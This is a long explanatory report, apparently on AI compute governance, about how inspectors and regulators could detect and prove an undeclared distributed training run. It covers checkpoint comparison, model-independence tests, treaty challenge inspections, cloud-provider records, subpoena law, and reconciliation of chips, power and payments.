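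Keys captured from memory may not decrypt old traffic, because many encrypted connections replace their keys every few minutes or every session and discard the old ones. A captured key might decrypt today's exchange but not the one the internet provider recorded last week.

Confidential computing can defeat even a prompt search. In this mode, which H100s support, the hardware hides a job's memory from everyone outside the job, including whoever controls the server. A company that rents chips may use it because it doesn't trust their owner, so finding it is not evidence of concealment. But if the company in the unit had rented its chips to a stranger, it might be unable to show the inspector what the chips were doing even if it wanted to. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators under an international agreement could disclose some keys or avoid the mode in regular operation, but an inspector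 at an undeclared site can't count on either.

### Copies that a court will accept

Specialists copy a disk through a device that blocks any change to the original. They calculate a hash of the original and of the copy, and matching hashes show that the two are identical. They also keep a written log of who held each item and when. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, gives guidelines for identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence. Under the standard, people who handle evidence should document and justify what they do.

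Memory is harder to authenticate because the original changes or disappears. A hash taken immediately after the capture shows that nobody has altered the file since, but it can't show that the capture was accurate. To judge accuracy, the court depends on the specialist's notes and on evidence that the tool works.

In a US federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a qualified person to meet this requirement with a written certificate instead of testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic system that produces accurate results, such as a server's connection log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, which that person normally verifies with a hash. The other side must receive notice and a chance to examine the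 material, and it can still dispute the evidence.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) could establish that a checkpoint presented in court is the one from the unit's disk, but not who put it there or which machines trained it.

### Signs that a node worked with others

Several kinds of file can connect a node with other sites. Most also have ordinary explanations.

| What the inspector finds | Why it matters | An ordinary explanation |
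|---|---|---|
| Addresses and public keys of other machines | They show where to look next, and a matching entry at the other site would confirm the connection | A private network for staff or backups |
| A counter of training rounds | Two sites in one run should have the same number at the same time | The firm downloaded a checkpoint that included the counter |
| An assigned share of the training data | "Part 7 of 20" implies 19 other parts | The software divides data among chips in the same room |
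| Code that merges updates from outside | The machine was equipped to join a run | The code came with a package and never ran |
| Checkpoints | The inspector can compare them directly with copies from elsewhere | Both sites started from the same public model |

Counting the chips helps the inspector interpret the numbers in a data assignment. Sixteen parts would fit the unit's own 16 H100s, but twenty would not. The inspector can check the batch size in a similar way. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) divide each batch of text equally among the nodes, so a node in a run of twenty handles a twentieth of it. If the unit's settings specify a batch twenty times larger than the one its chips processed, the inspector should ask where the rest was processed.

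Merging code does not prove that a node trained with others, even if logs show that it ran. Charles and colleagues also tested DiLoCo on a single node, with no other nodes to exchange updates with. The node still applies the second optimiser periodically, and this reduced prediction error slightly compared with conventional training at every model size they compared, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. A small firm could therefore have a good reason to use DiLoCo on a single node. The inspector needs evidence that some of the merged updates came from outside the node.

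### Comparing the model at two sites

The copies of the model can provide that evidence. In ordinary DiLoCo, they are identical at the start of each round and then differ until the next exchange. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges, but its nodes still start each interval with identical parameters.

Inspectors comparing two sites should look for the copy of the parameters from the start of the round. Current parameters copied at arbitrary moments will usually differ between the sites, even if both belong to one run. In the algorithm that Charles and colleagues set out, a node calculates its update by subtracting its current parameters from the ones it started the round with, so it has to keep the earlier copy or be able to retrieve it. In a run with INTELLECT-1's timing, that copy would be the same at every node throughout the 38 minutes of separate training.

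A single match between the parameters stored at two sites does not prove that the sites belong to the same run, since two unconnected firms may have downloaded the same public model. But once each firm trains on its own clients' data, their copies diverge and stay different. In a joint run, the copies diverge during each round and become identical again when the sites receive the merged model. If two sites hold identical, unpublished parameters from rounds 200, 201 and 202, and each trained on different data in between, they were almost certainly receiving the same merged model.

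One site might still be storing the other's backups. Comparing the state of the inner optimiser, which each node uses between exchanges, helps to rule this out. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) notes that nodes in a DiLoCo-type run never share this state and that each builds its own from the data it has seen. Two working nodes would therefore have the same parameters at the start of a round but different optimiser states, whereas a full backup would match the original in both.

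Matching parameters show that a node received the shared model, but not that the run used its work. A Covenant-72B node, for example, could have downloaded the results of a round for which the software had not selected its update. An analyst could look for the node's own update in the next merged one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If k nodes sent equally large but otherwise unrelated updates, each would have a similarity of

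1/√k

with their average. For 20 nodes, that is about 0.22, while an outsider's update would score about zero.

In practice, the difference would be smaller because nodes that start from the same model and train on similar text change it in partly similar ways, so an outsider's update would also resemble the average. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) found that nodes' updates were less similar in larger models, which should make a participant easier to distinguish. The analyst would also have to subtract the momentum that the second optimiser carries over from earlier rounds. None of the studies described here tested this calculation as a way to identify contributors.

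Some training methods never produce completely matching copies of the model. Streaming DiLoCo synchronises different parts of the model in turn, as Rahman explains, so the inspector would have to compare the copies part by part. In one method from *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025), updates arrive a round late and the nodes never synchronise their separate copies. *LACCO* (2026) warns that copies can drift apart over time under a related method, although LACCO's own method keeps them consistent. Even in ordinary DiLoCo, nodes that calculate the merged model separately on different chips may round the last digits differently. A single different digit changes the hash, so the inspector should compare the numbers themselves before concluding that two copies don't match.

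### Testing whether two models have a common origin

When there is no exact match, an analyst can check whether two models descend from the same starting point. Developers begin training a new model with random parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of the hypothesis that two models began from separate random starts.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Normal training does not reorder them, so if two models have a common ancestor, the first unit in one should still resemble the first unit in the other. There is no reason to expect this resemblance between models that began separately.

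The simplest version of the test measures how similar two models are, shuffles the units of one, and measures again. If the original order gives a closer match than each of 99 random shuffles, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent) is 1 in 100. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, checks how well the pairs keep their original order, and combines the results from all the layers.

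Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on all 210 pairs that can be formed from 21 public models with the same design. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. For those pairs, the faster version gave p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to represent. The developers of one related model had copied it from Llama 2 and then trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

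They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same method and data, but with different random starts and the text in a different order. Over four stages of training and four versions of the test, the lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16 results. An innocent firm's model should therefore not appear related to a suspected run just because both used the same software and training text.

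Reordering the units after training would defeat the basic tests, so Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust one. It still recognised related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, but its p-values are supported by experiments rather than a mathematical guarantee. It can also compare separate parts of models, and correctly identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make a smaller model. An inspector could use it on a node that holds only a slice of a model, as in Orion-100B, if a fuller copy were available from another site.

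Two models can test as related because both were adapted from the same public model. If the company in the unit adapts Llama 2 for its clients, its models will test as related to every other adaptation of Llama 2. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would then be correct but would not be evidence of a joint run. Before drawing any conclusion from a match, the analyst must test both sites' models against the likely public models.

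If both sites used the same public model, the analyst needs to check whether they also share any later work. Identical unpublished checkpoints would show that they do. The analyst could also compare how each site changed the public model, but two unconnected firms that train it on similar text may change it in similar ways. To estimate how much similarity to expect from unconnected work, the analyst could fine-tune the public model several times, separately, on comparable data.

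A finding of independence can help the defence. If the robust test shows no relationship between the only model on the unit and the model in a suspected run, the unit was probably not training the run's model, although it might have trained another model and deleted it.

### Re-running part of the training

The inspector can also check whether the unit's own data and chips account for the changes in its model. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which a verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the declared code and data turn the earlier checkpoint into the later one, that supports the log. They trace the idea to proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal for showing that someone had performed the training behind a model. Because the verifier repeats only a sample of the training, the check takes far less computation than the original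 run.

In the hypothetical case, the company might hand over a base model, a client's data and a series of checkpoints. Re-running a few segments of the training would show whether its account of that job was true, but not what the chips did the rest of the time.

The method could also expose a joint run, though the published work does not test it for this purpose. Between two exchanges, a node trains only on its own data, so a re-run from the local records should reproduce the change in the model. Across an exchange, the re-run should fail, because most of the change comes from other nodes. For a firm that used DiLoCo without partners, the re-run would succeed in both cases. If it succeeded between exchanges and failed at every exchange, missing or damaged records would be a poor explanation.

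An inspector can rarely reproduce a training segment exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and accelerators don't always add them in the same order. Results can also vary with the type of chip. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier can either control these variations, possibly at significant cost, or measure them and allow for them. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record. The inspector would do best to use the seized machines, repeat each segment several times to see how much the results vary, and keep the segments short so small differences have less time to grow.

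An operator may also fabricate a log. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as whether the model remembers the text it saw most recently and whether its parameters change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. A genuine DiLoCo log may fail the smoothness check, because the parameters may jump at every exchange. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on these methods have been limited and that someone may find new ways to get around them. The inspector at the unit also has only what the operator happened to save, and cannot re-run the training without the data, their order and the optimiser state.

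### Why several sites need inspecting at once

All the comparisons between sites require copies from the same part of the run. A node that saved a checkpoint from each of Covenant-72B's roughly 68 rounds a day would need nearly 10 terabytes daily for the parameters alone, so an operator would probably delete most old checkpoints. Inspectors who visited two sites a week apart might find no round in common.

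A few minutes' difference between captures matters less when the visits are simultaneous. If two teams captured the memory five minutes apart in a run with INTELLECT-1's 46-minute cycle, a new round would begin between the captures about one time in nine. Saved copies from two successive rounds at each site would solve this.

A visit to one site also warns the operators of the others, who can then erase their machines. With a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, they may be able to carry on training, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the suspected network. A regulator that has found only one node can't do this, and has to choose between watching the node's traffic for longer, in the hope of finding others, and searching now before the evidence disappears.

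### Challenge inspections under an international agreement

Inspectors would need a treaty right to enter a site in another country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, but only three include re-running declared work.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that allows challenge inspections when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the country concerned must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. Each country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless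 the Council changes the limit.

The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness because the Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory. MIRI's post also envisions random inspections, but the draft's paragraph on challenge inspections requires credible information. For a small site, that information would have to come from a source other than satellites, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable only for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

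In those 24 hours, a node with INTELLECT-1's timing would also complete about 31 more rounds. Someone could erase its disks over the internet, and guards at the gate could not stop them. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding evidence if the Council also ordered the operator to preserve its data, which the paragraph does not require.

The annual limit would matter for larger networks. Rahman's simulation suggests that two nodes with 16 H100s each could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, while reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 nodes with 16 GH200s, another Nvidia chip. If each site counted as a separate inspection, visiting all 34 in one country would exceed the limit. Rahman cites a precedent for a similar number of visits, noting that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

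Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But in their paragraph on challenge inspections, they do not specify whether inspectors may copy memory and disks or require the operator to unlock them. Exact comparison would fit these limits most easily, because inspectors could hash the parameters at each site and take away only the hashes. The tests by Zhu and colleagues need the parameters themselves, and a re-run also needs the training data, so a country would have to let a trusted team do that work on its territory or allow the model to be taken abroad.

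## Contracts, customer records and logs held by providers

The operator of a node can erase its own disks, but not the records kept by the companies that rented it space, supplied its broadband and perhaps stored its files. If the operator rents chips from a cloud company, or rents its own chips to others, there should also be contracts and bills. These records help most in establishing facts that power readings and checkpoints can't, such as who controlled the work, what that person knew and how long the work lasted.

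A compute provider, meaning a company that rents out chips, is usually not a "provider" in the AI Act's sense.

### What each document can prove

Under a hosting contract, one company keeps another's machines in its building. The contract should show who owns the chips and who may enter the room, but the host may not know what the machines do. A contract between a host and the organiser of a run would be far more useful as evidence. If the host agreed to provide eight months of chip time for a named model in return for a share of the rewards, the contract would help show that other nodes were involved, who initiated the training and what the host knew.

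Compute providers usually charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the number of chip-hours billed limits how much computing the customer could have done. A bill for 16 H100s over a 30-day month would cover 11,520 chip-hours, or at most 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. A customer would need at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach the European systemic-risk threshold. The bill doesn't show how much of the possible computing the customer did, because an idle chip usually costs as much as a busy one.

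When many people share a group of machines, a program called a job scheduler decides whose work runs next. Its log normally records each job's user, number of chips, and start and end times. If jobs at two sites repeatedly stopped and restarted together, the logs would show this more precisely than traffic records could. But a customer that rents whole machines often runs its own scheduler, in which case the provider has no such log.

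| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting or cloud contract | Who controlled the chips, and for what period | What the chips did |
| Identity check | Which person or company opened the account | Whether they were acting for someone else |
| Invoice | Who was responsible for the bill | Who used the chips |
| Metered chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How much the customer did |
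| Job-scheduler log | When each job ran, on how many chips and for which user | Which model the job trained |
| Access log | That one account or key controlled machines at two sites | Who was using the account |
| Storage and transfer records | That two accounts uploaded or downloaded the same file | What an encrypted file contained |

If a run exchanges updates through shared storage, as Covenant-72B did, a complete download log could show which accounts or internet addresses took part. But such a log may not exist. Amazon's storage service, for example, logs individual downloads only if the customer turns that logging on.

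### What compute providers already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what compute providers record, based on conversations with providers and the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. They also record the hardware each customer orders, the hours of use, and the power consumption and network traffic of groups of machines. Some measure how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally collect a customer's code, training data or settings, because they design their services so that they can't inspect this information.

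According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company's customers can falsify much of the information about their identity but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing measurements. A regulator should therefore trust the company's figures for how much a customer used more than its information about who the customer was.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers scrutinise their largest customers more closely. A provider could investigate who ultimately owns the customer, as banks do with high-risk clients, and compare the customer's declared work with its measured use. They suggest regulators could exempt smaller customers, which would keep costs down but leave out a firm renting 16 chips. Existing European reporting rules have a similar gap. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use and data traffic, but the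 unit in the invented case would need only about 20 kilowatts.

In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The reporting requirement relied on Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded.

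Export controls have since created customer checks by another route. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Under a broader interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that amount at roughly 760 H100s.

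The rule counts computing at "linked data centers" together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. If 48 units like the one in the invented case were linked and all served one Chinese company, they would exceed the limit. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, and can't protect themselves by avoiding questions. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

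Katten advises data centres to ask customers whether they will train models, secure a contractual right to audit them, and add up each customer group's computing across linked sites. Those records would be very useful to a regulator looking for a distributed run. But the rule concerns only customers connected with the restricted countries, and ChinaTalk says the rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States. It may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to expand the department's authority.

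### Adding up the work of three accounts

Seferis and Fist propose a procedure that uses such records to look for compute structuring. It first classifies each workload, meaning a computing job that a customer submits. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds all three thresholds, which are for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". A job that exceeds none is "non-training", and the procedure then ignores it. If the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10²⁴, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one run.

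The second step adds up one customer's remaining jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, then both kinds together. The customer becomes "to-be-inspected" if any of these totals reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years.

Suppose that accounts A, B and C each perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in twelve months. A and B run in the same year and exchange updates. C starts the next year with the model that they produced. At the three-year setting, the speed threshold is

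10²⁶ ÷ 3 years ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and the procedure gives these results if one customer holds all three accounts:

| Jobs added together | Total operations | Operations a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one account | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10¹⁸ | No flag |
| A, then C | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10¹⁸ | No flag |
| A and B at the same time | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.90 × 10¹⁸ | To be inspected |
| A and B, then C | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.43 × 10¹⁸ | To be inspected |

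The procedure flags the customer because of its speed, although the customer's total is still below the legal limit. That total is an overestimate, since the procedure uses the hardware's theoretical capacity and real training achieves less. The procedure also adds up jobs that run in sequence without checking that one continued the other's model, so a firm that trained several unrelated models in turn could reach the limit. Two jobs might also exchange a lot of data because they share training text. The flag is therefore a good reason to ask the customer what it was doing, but it doesn't prove that the accounts trained one model or that anyone broke the law.

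Identifying the customer is harder than the arithmetic and must come first, because the procedure starts from a single customer identity. If A, B and C belong to three companies with different names, the procedure produces three results and flags none of them, unless somebody has already discovered that one organisation controls all three. Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies could share customer identifiers instead of names, but this works only if every cloud company gives the same customer the same identifier. The procedure as written also covers only jobs that are running or scheduled. By the time C started, A and B would no longer be on the list unless the cloud company kept finished jobs there.

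Small nodes may not get past the first step of the procedure. The 16 H100s in the rented unit have about a sixty-seventh of the threshold speed, and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations even at full theoretical speed. The unit could get past this step only if a fast link connected its servers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that a hundred small jobs would be harder to detect than ten larger ones.

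The threshold for data exchange could also be set too high. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of conventional training. But the method used to train Covenant-72B reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold, so a threshold 1,000 times below conventional traffic would miss a run of the same size that used that method.

### Public ledgers that name only keys

A decentralised run may not involve a cloud account. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which new nodes join without approval and other nodes verify cryptographic proofs of their work. If such a network pays its contributors through a blockchain, a public ledger may record the payments and perhaps the contributions. Anyone could read that ledger without a subpoena, and no single company could delete it after 30 days.

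But the ledger identifies contributors only by their public keys, which are long numbers. Whoever holds the matching private key can act under that identity. A cloud company's records usually give a name, but unlike the ledger, they may be deleted by the company, and the regulator needs a legal power to obtain them.

Searching a node can link it to a public key on the ledger. If an inspector found a private key on the node's disk, a specialist could sign a test message with it and check the signature against the public key. If the signature was valid, payments to that key from March to August would be evidence that the node had contributed for six months, whereas matching checkpoints from one week in August would be evidence only for that week.

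A key on the disk in August doesn't prove that the same company held it in March. If the holder converted the payments to ordinary money at an exchange, the exchange's customer records might include the holder's name.

### More detailed logs inside AI companies

Existing cloud records seldom identify the model that a job trained. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose logs that would come much closer to doing so. The logs are meant to verify that AI companies have moved computing away from work that makes AI more capable, a shift intended to slow AI progress.

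Each company would log all the computing it uses. For each research job, the log would list the owner, the type of chip, the time, the chip-hours, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. When a company ran a finished model, the log would identify the model and record whether its output was later used in training. An investigator could use these entries to trace a model's training from one job to the next, including jobs at sites that only generated attempts for reinforcement learning.

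The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much capacity was idle, and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The report would describe a random sample of about 30 projects the company had classified as not advancing AI's capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

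They don't consider this basic version robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. That figure is a projection for a proposed system, so it can't be compared with an error rate from completed audits.

If the remainder is 6 per cent of a company's computing, it is still large. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have 6,000 unaccounted for, and at 40 per cent of capacity those chips could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in seven weeks. The proposal would make it harder for a known AI company to hide a run, but an operator outside the scheme would have no such log. Dean and Larsen list computing outside a company's declared systems among the loopholes that worry them most.

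### Demanding records under the AI Act

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents only if they help it assess whether a model's provider has complied with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, for which it can request access through an interface or the source code. The power to request information applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

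Both articles apply only to the provider of the model, so the Commission can't use them to make a landlord, an internet provider or a cloud company hand over records about a customer. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also provide models, but a request to Google under Article 91 has to concern Google's own compliance. The Commission can ask a known developer for its cloud bills, but if it has found only a node, it doesn't yet know which developer to ask.

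Competition law has no such gap, because Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission require information from any firm, even one it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. Because of this difference, the Commission may not be able to build a case about a distributed run the way it builds a cartel case, even if the courts applied similar tests to the evidence.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act sought more power over AI systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, but that power would not help with a host that supplies only chips. The Commission can also adopt procedural rules for cases that may end in a fine under Article 101, but these rules can't extend Article 91 to other companies.

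### American subpoenas

American agencies can often demand records from companies they haven't accused of anything. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may seek information just to check that a company is obeying the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, and its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. Under state law, California's Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas before filing suit, so a possible breach of SB 53 could justify demanding the lease from the unit's landlord.

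A demand to a cloud company is more complicated because of the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that protects customers' data. The Act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, which probably includes most companies that rent out chips online. A government agency with an authorised subpoena can obtain the customer's name and address, type and length of service, session times, assigned network addresses and means of payment.

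Most other customer records require a warrant, a special court order or the customer's consent. The special order is available only for a criminal investigation, and SB 53 relies on civil penalties. California's Attorney General could therefore use a subpoena to make the cloud company identify the customer who rented the chips, but might be unable to make the company disclose job logs or detailed traffic records. The practical solution is to demand the logs from the customer directly.

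The customer might delete the logs before an agency can obtain them. The Stored Communications Act allows a government agency to require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process, and to renew that request for another 90 days. An agency should send the request before it contacts the customer.

### Records held in another country

The nodes of one run may be in several countries, but one company may hold the records about them. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a company subject to American jurisdiction that receives a valid warrant, order or subpoena under the Stored Communications Act must produce data under its control, even if it stores the data abroad. The Act does not give civil regulators any new kind of legal demand.

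The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and covers only serious crime. An unreported training run that leads to a civil penalty would not qualify.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to preserve data or to produce it, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. It has a similar limit, because the orders are available only in criminal matters and a fine under the AI Act is administrative. The Regulation also excludes data-processing services unless storage is a defining part of what the customer buys. A company that only rents out chips might therefore argue that it isn't covered.

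For an unreported run, the regulator usually depends on voluntary cooperation or on a foreign regulator that can demand the records itself. If the inspector also found evidence of smuggling or fraud, criminal investigators could use faster routes to get the records. The law and any conditions attached to the data would determine whether they could share what they obtained with an AI regulator.

### Using the records in court

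A lawyer for the accused company may object that a cloud company's records are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. In US federal courts, Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone who knew the facts, or was told them by someone who did, must have made the record at about the time of the event. The business must also have made and kept such records as a regular practice. The person responsible for the records can certify that they meet these conditions instead of testifying, but the judge can still exclude a record if the other side shows that it is untrustworthy.

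Some of the most useful records can be admitted without a hearsay exception. Many American courts hold that data a machine generates automatically are not hearsay, because no person made a statement. Metered chip-hours and access logs would often qualify, though the regulator would still have to show that the system worked correctly. A customer's description of its planned work is a statement by a person, but the regulator can use it against that customer as an opposing party's statement.

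A cloud company's bill would be harder to challenge than a log from the suspected operator's own machines, particularly if the operator offered the log in its own defence. The cloud company has a commercial reason to measure chip-hours correctly and usually has no stake in whether its customer took part in a distributed run. That commercial reason is weaker when the provider is itself a suspect, as the small company in the invented case would be if it claimed to have rented its 16 chips to a stranger.

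## Tracing chips, payments and people

An investigator can check whether a company's records agree with one another and with the equipment at the site. Forensic accountants call this reconciliation. It can reveal that the company has more chips than the investigator found, or that someone else is paying for them.

### Counting the chips

For hardware, the books should balance like this:

chips bought = chips located + chips resold + chips retired

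Suppose suppliers' invoices show that the company in the invented case bought 48 H100s. The inspector found 16, and the company can document the sale of another 8. The missing 24 would fill three ordinary servers. They might be running at a second site, in storage, or with a buyer who got no receipt. The gap is a good reason to question the company and its delivery firm, but it doesn't prove that a second node exists.

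An indictment filed in California in September 2026 relies on this kind of comparison. The indictment cites a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million, and a packing list that gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Neither document was suspicious on its own, but prosecutors also have an email in which an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China.

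Inspectors must count only working chips. Super Micro Computer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers were already gone, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An inspector should therefore switch the machines on, read the serial numbers stored in the chips and compare them with the labels and the supplier's records.

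### Checking the electricity bill

Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Two of them running at that level for 100 days would use

2 × 10.2 kW × 2,400 hours = 48,960 kWh

Real training uses less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum of about 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which reduces the total to 40,320 kWh. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, the electricity bill for a unit that trained constantly should show about 48,000 kWh.

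| Invoice for 100 days | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kWh | The 16 chips were busy nearly all the time | Other equipment used part of the electricity |
| 15,000 kWh | The chips were idle, switched off or elsewhere for most of the period | Part of the supply is on another meter |
| 100,000 kWh | The unit held about twice as much equipment as the inspector found | A neighbouring tenant shares the meter |

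An electricity invoice that matches the estimate for busy chips doesn't show whose model they were training, because client work and a distributed run use the same electricity. It is more useful to compare the invoice with the work the company declares. Suppose the invoice is for 50,000 kWh and the company can document only one client job, the twelve-day fine-tuning described earlier. That job would have used about 6,000 kWh. If each server used 2 kilowatts when idle, idling for the other 88 days would add about 10,000 kWh. The remaining 34,000 kWh is roughly the extra electricity the servers would have needed to be busy throughout those 88 days. The company might have been doing its own research or renting the chips to someone else, but it would have to explain how the chips were used.

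This method can't detect a short undeclared job, because the difference between the two servers' rated and measured power comes to about 8,600 kWh over 100 days, enough to run them for three weeks. The rent for a small unit may also include electricity, in which case there is no invoice to check.

### What the records proved in Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation of chip smuggling, combined evidence from payments, shipping papers and witnesses. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against them remain unproven.

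The payments connected Hsu's orders to buyers abroad. The Wire China, drawing on court documents, reports that Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo, a computer manufacturer, as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. He told Lenovo that the customer was an AI company in Thailand.

In *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent describes delivery orders that gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Agents learned what was inside from a representative of the warehouse company, who had watched workers open the boxes and gave agents photographs of the Nvidia equipment.

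| Evidence in Operation Gatekeeper | What it helped to show | What similar evidence could show about a distributed run |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Companies in China and Hong Kong funded a Texas company's purchases | One organiser paid for chips at several sites |
| Shipping records | Chips passed through Singapore and Malaysia to China | One order supplied several sites |
| Statements to the seller | Hsu gave a false customer | The buyer concealed who would use the chips |
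| The warehouse representative's account and photographs | The pallets held Nvidia equipment | Who installed the machines, and when |
| A worker's statement | Who had hired him to relabel the boxes, and how he was paid | Who gave instructions at each site |

This evidence concerned export, so prosecutors had to establish where the chips were going and what the defendants knew, but not what anyone computed with them afterwards. With equally good records of 16 chips arriving at each of twenty units, a regulator could show that one buyer supplied twenty sites, but would still have to prove that the sites trained one model. Because Hsu pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the documents in his case.

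Rahman argues that financial investigators can easily detect private purchases of AI hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller purchases are harder to notice. Hao Global's first order, for 60 circuit boards holding up to eight H100s each, cost $10.8 million and reached Hong Kong before agents intercepted a later shipment. Those boards could have supplied 30 units like the one in the invented case. Someone who bought the same chips for use in the United States would have had no export papers to falsify, giving investigators even less reason to look.

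### Establishing who controls a company

Tenants who seem unrelated may share a payer, a supplier, a technician or a batch of serial numbers, but some of these links are stronger evidence of a connection than others. Few companies sell H100 servers, so many unrelated customers have the same supplier, and unrelated tenants in the same area may use the same technician. Chips with consecutive serial numbers probably came from one order, but a dealer may have divided it among several buyers. A single account that pays the rent at every site is much stronger evidence, unless it belongs to a lender or a property management company.

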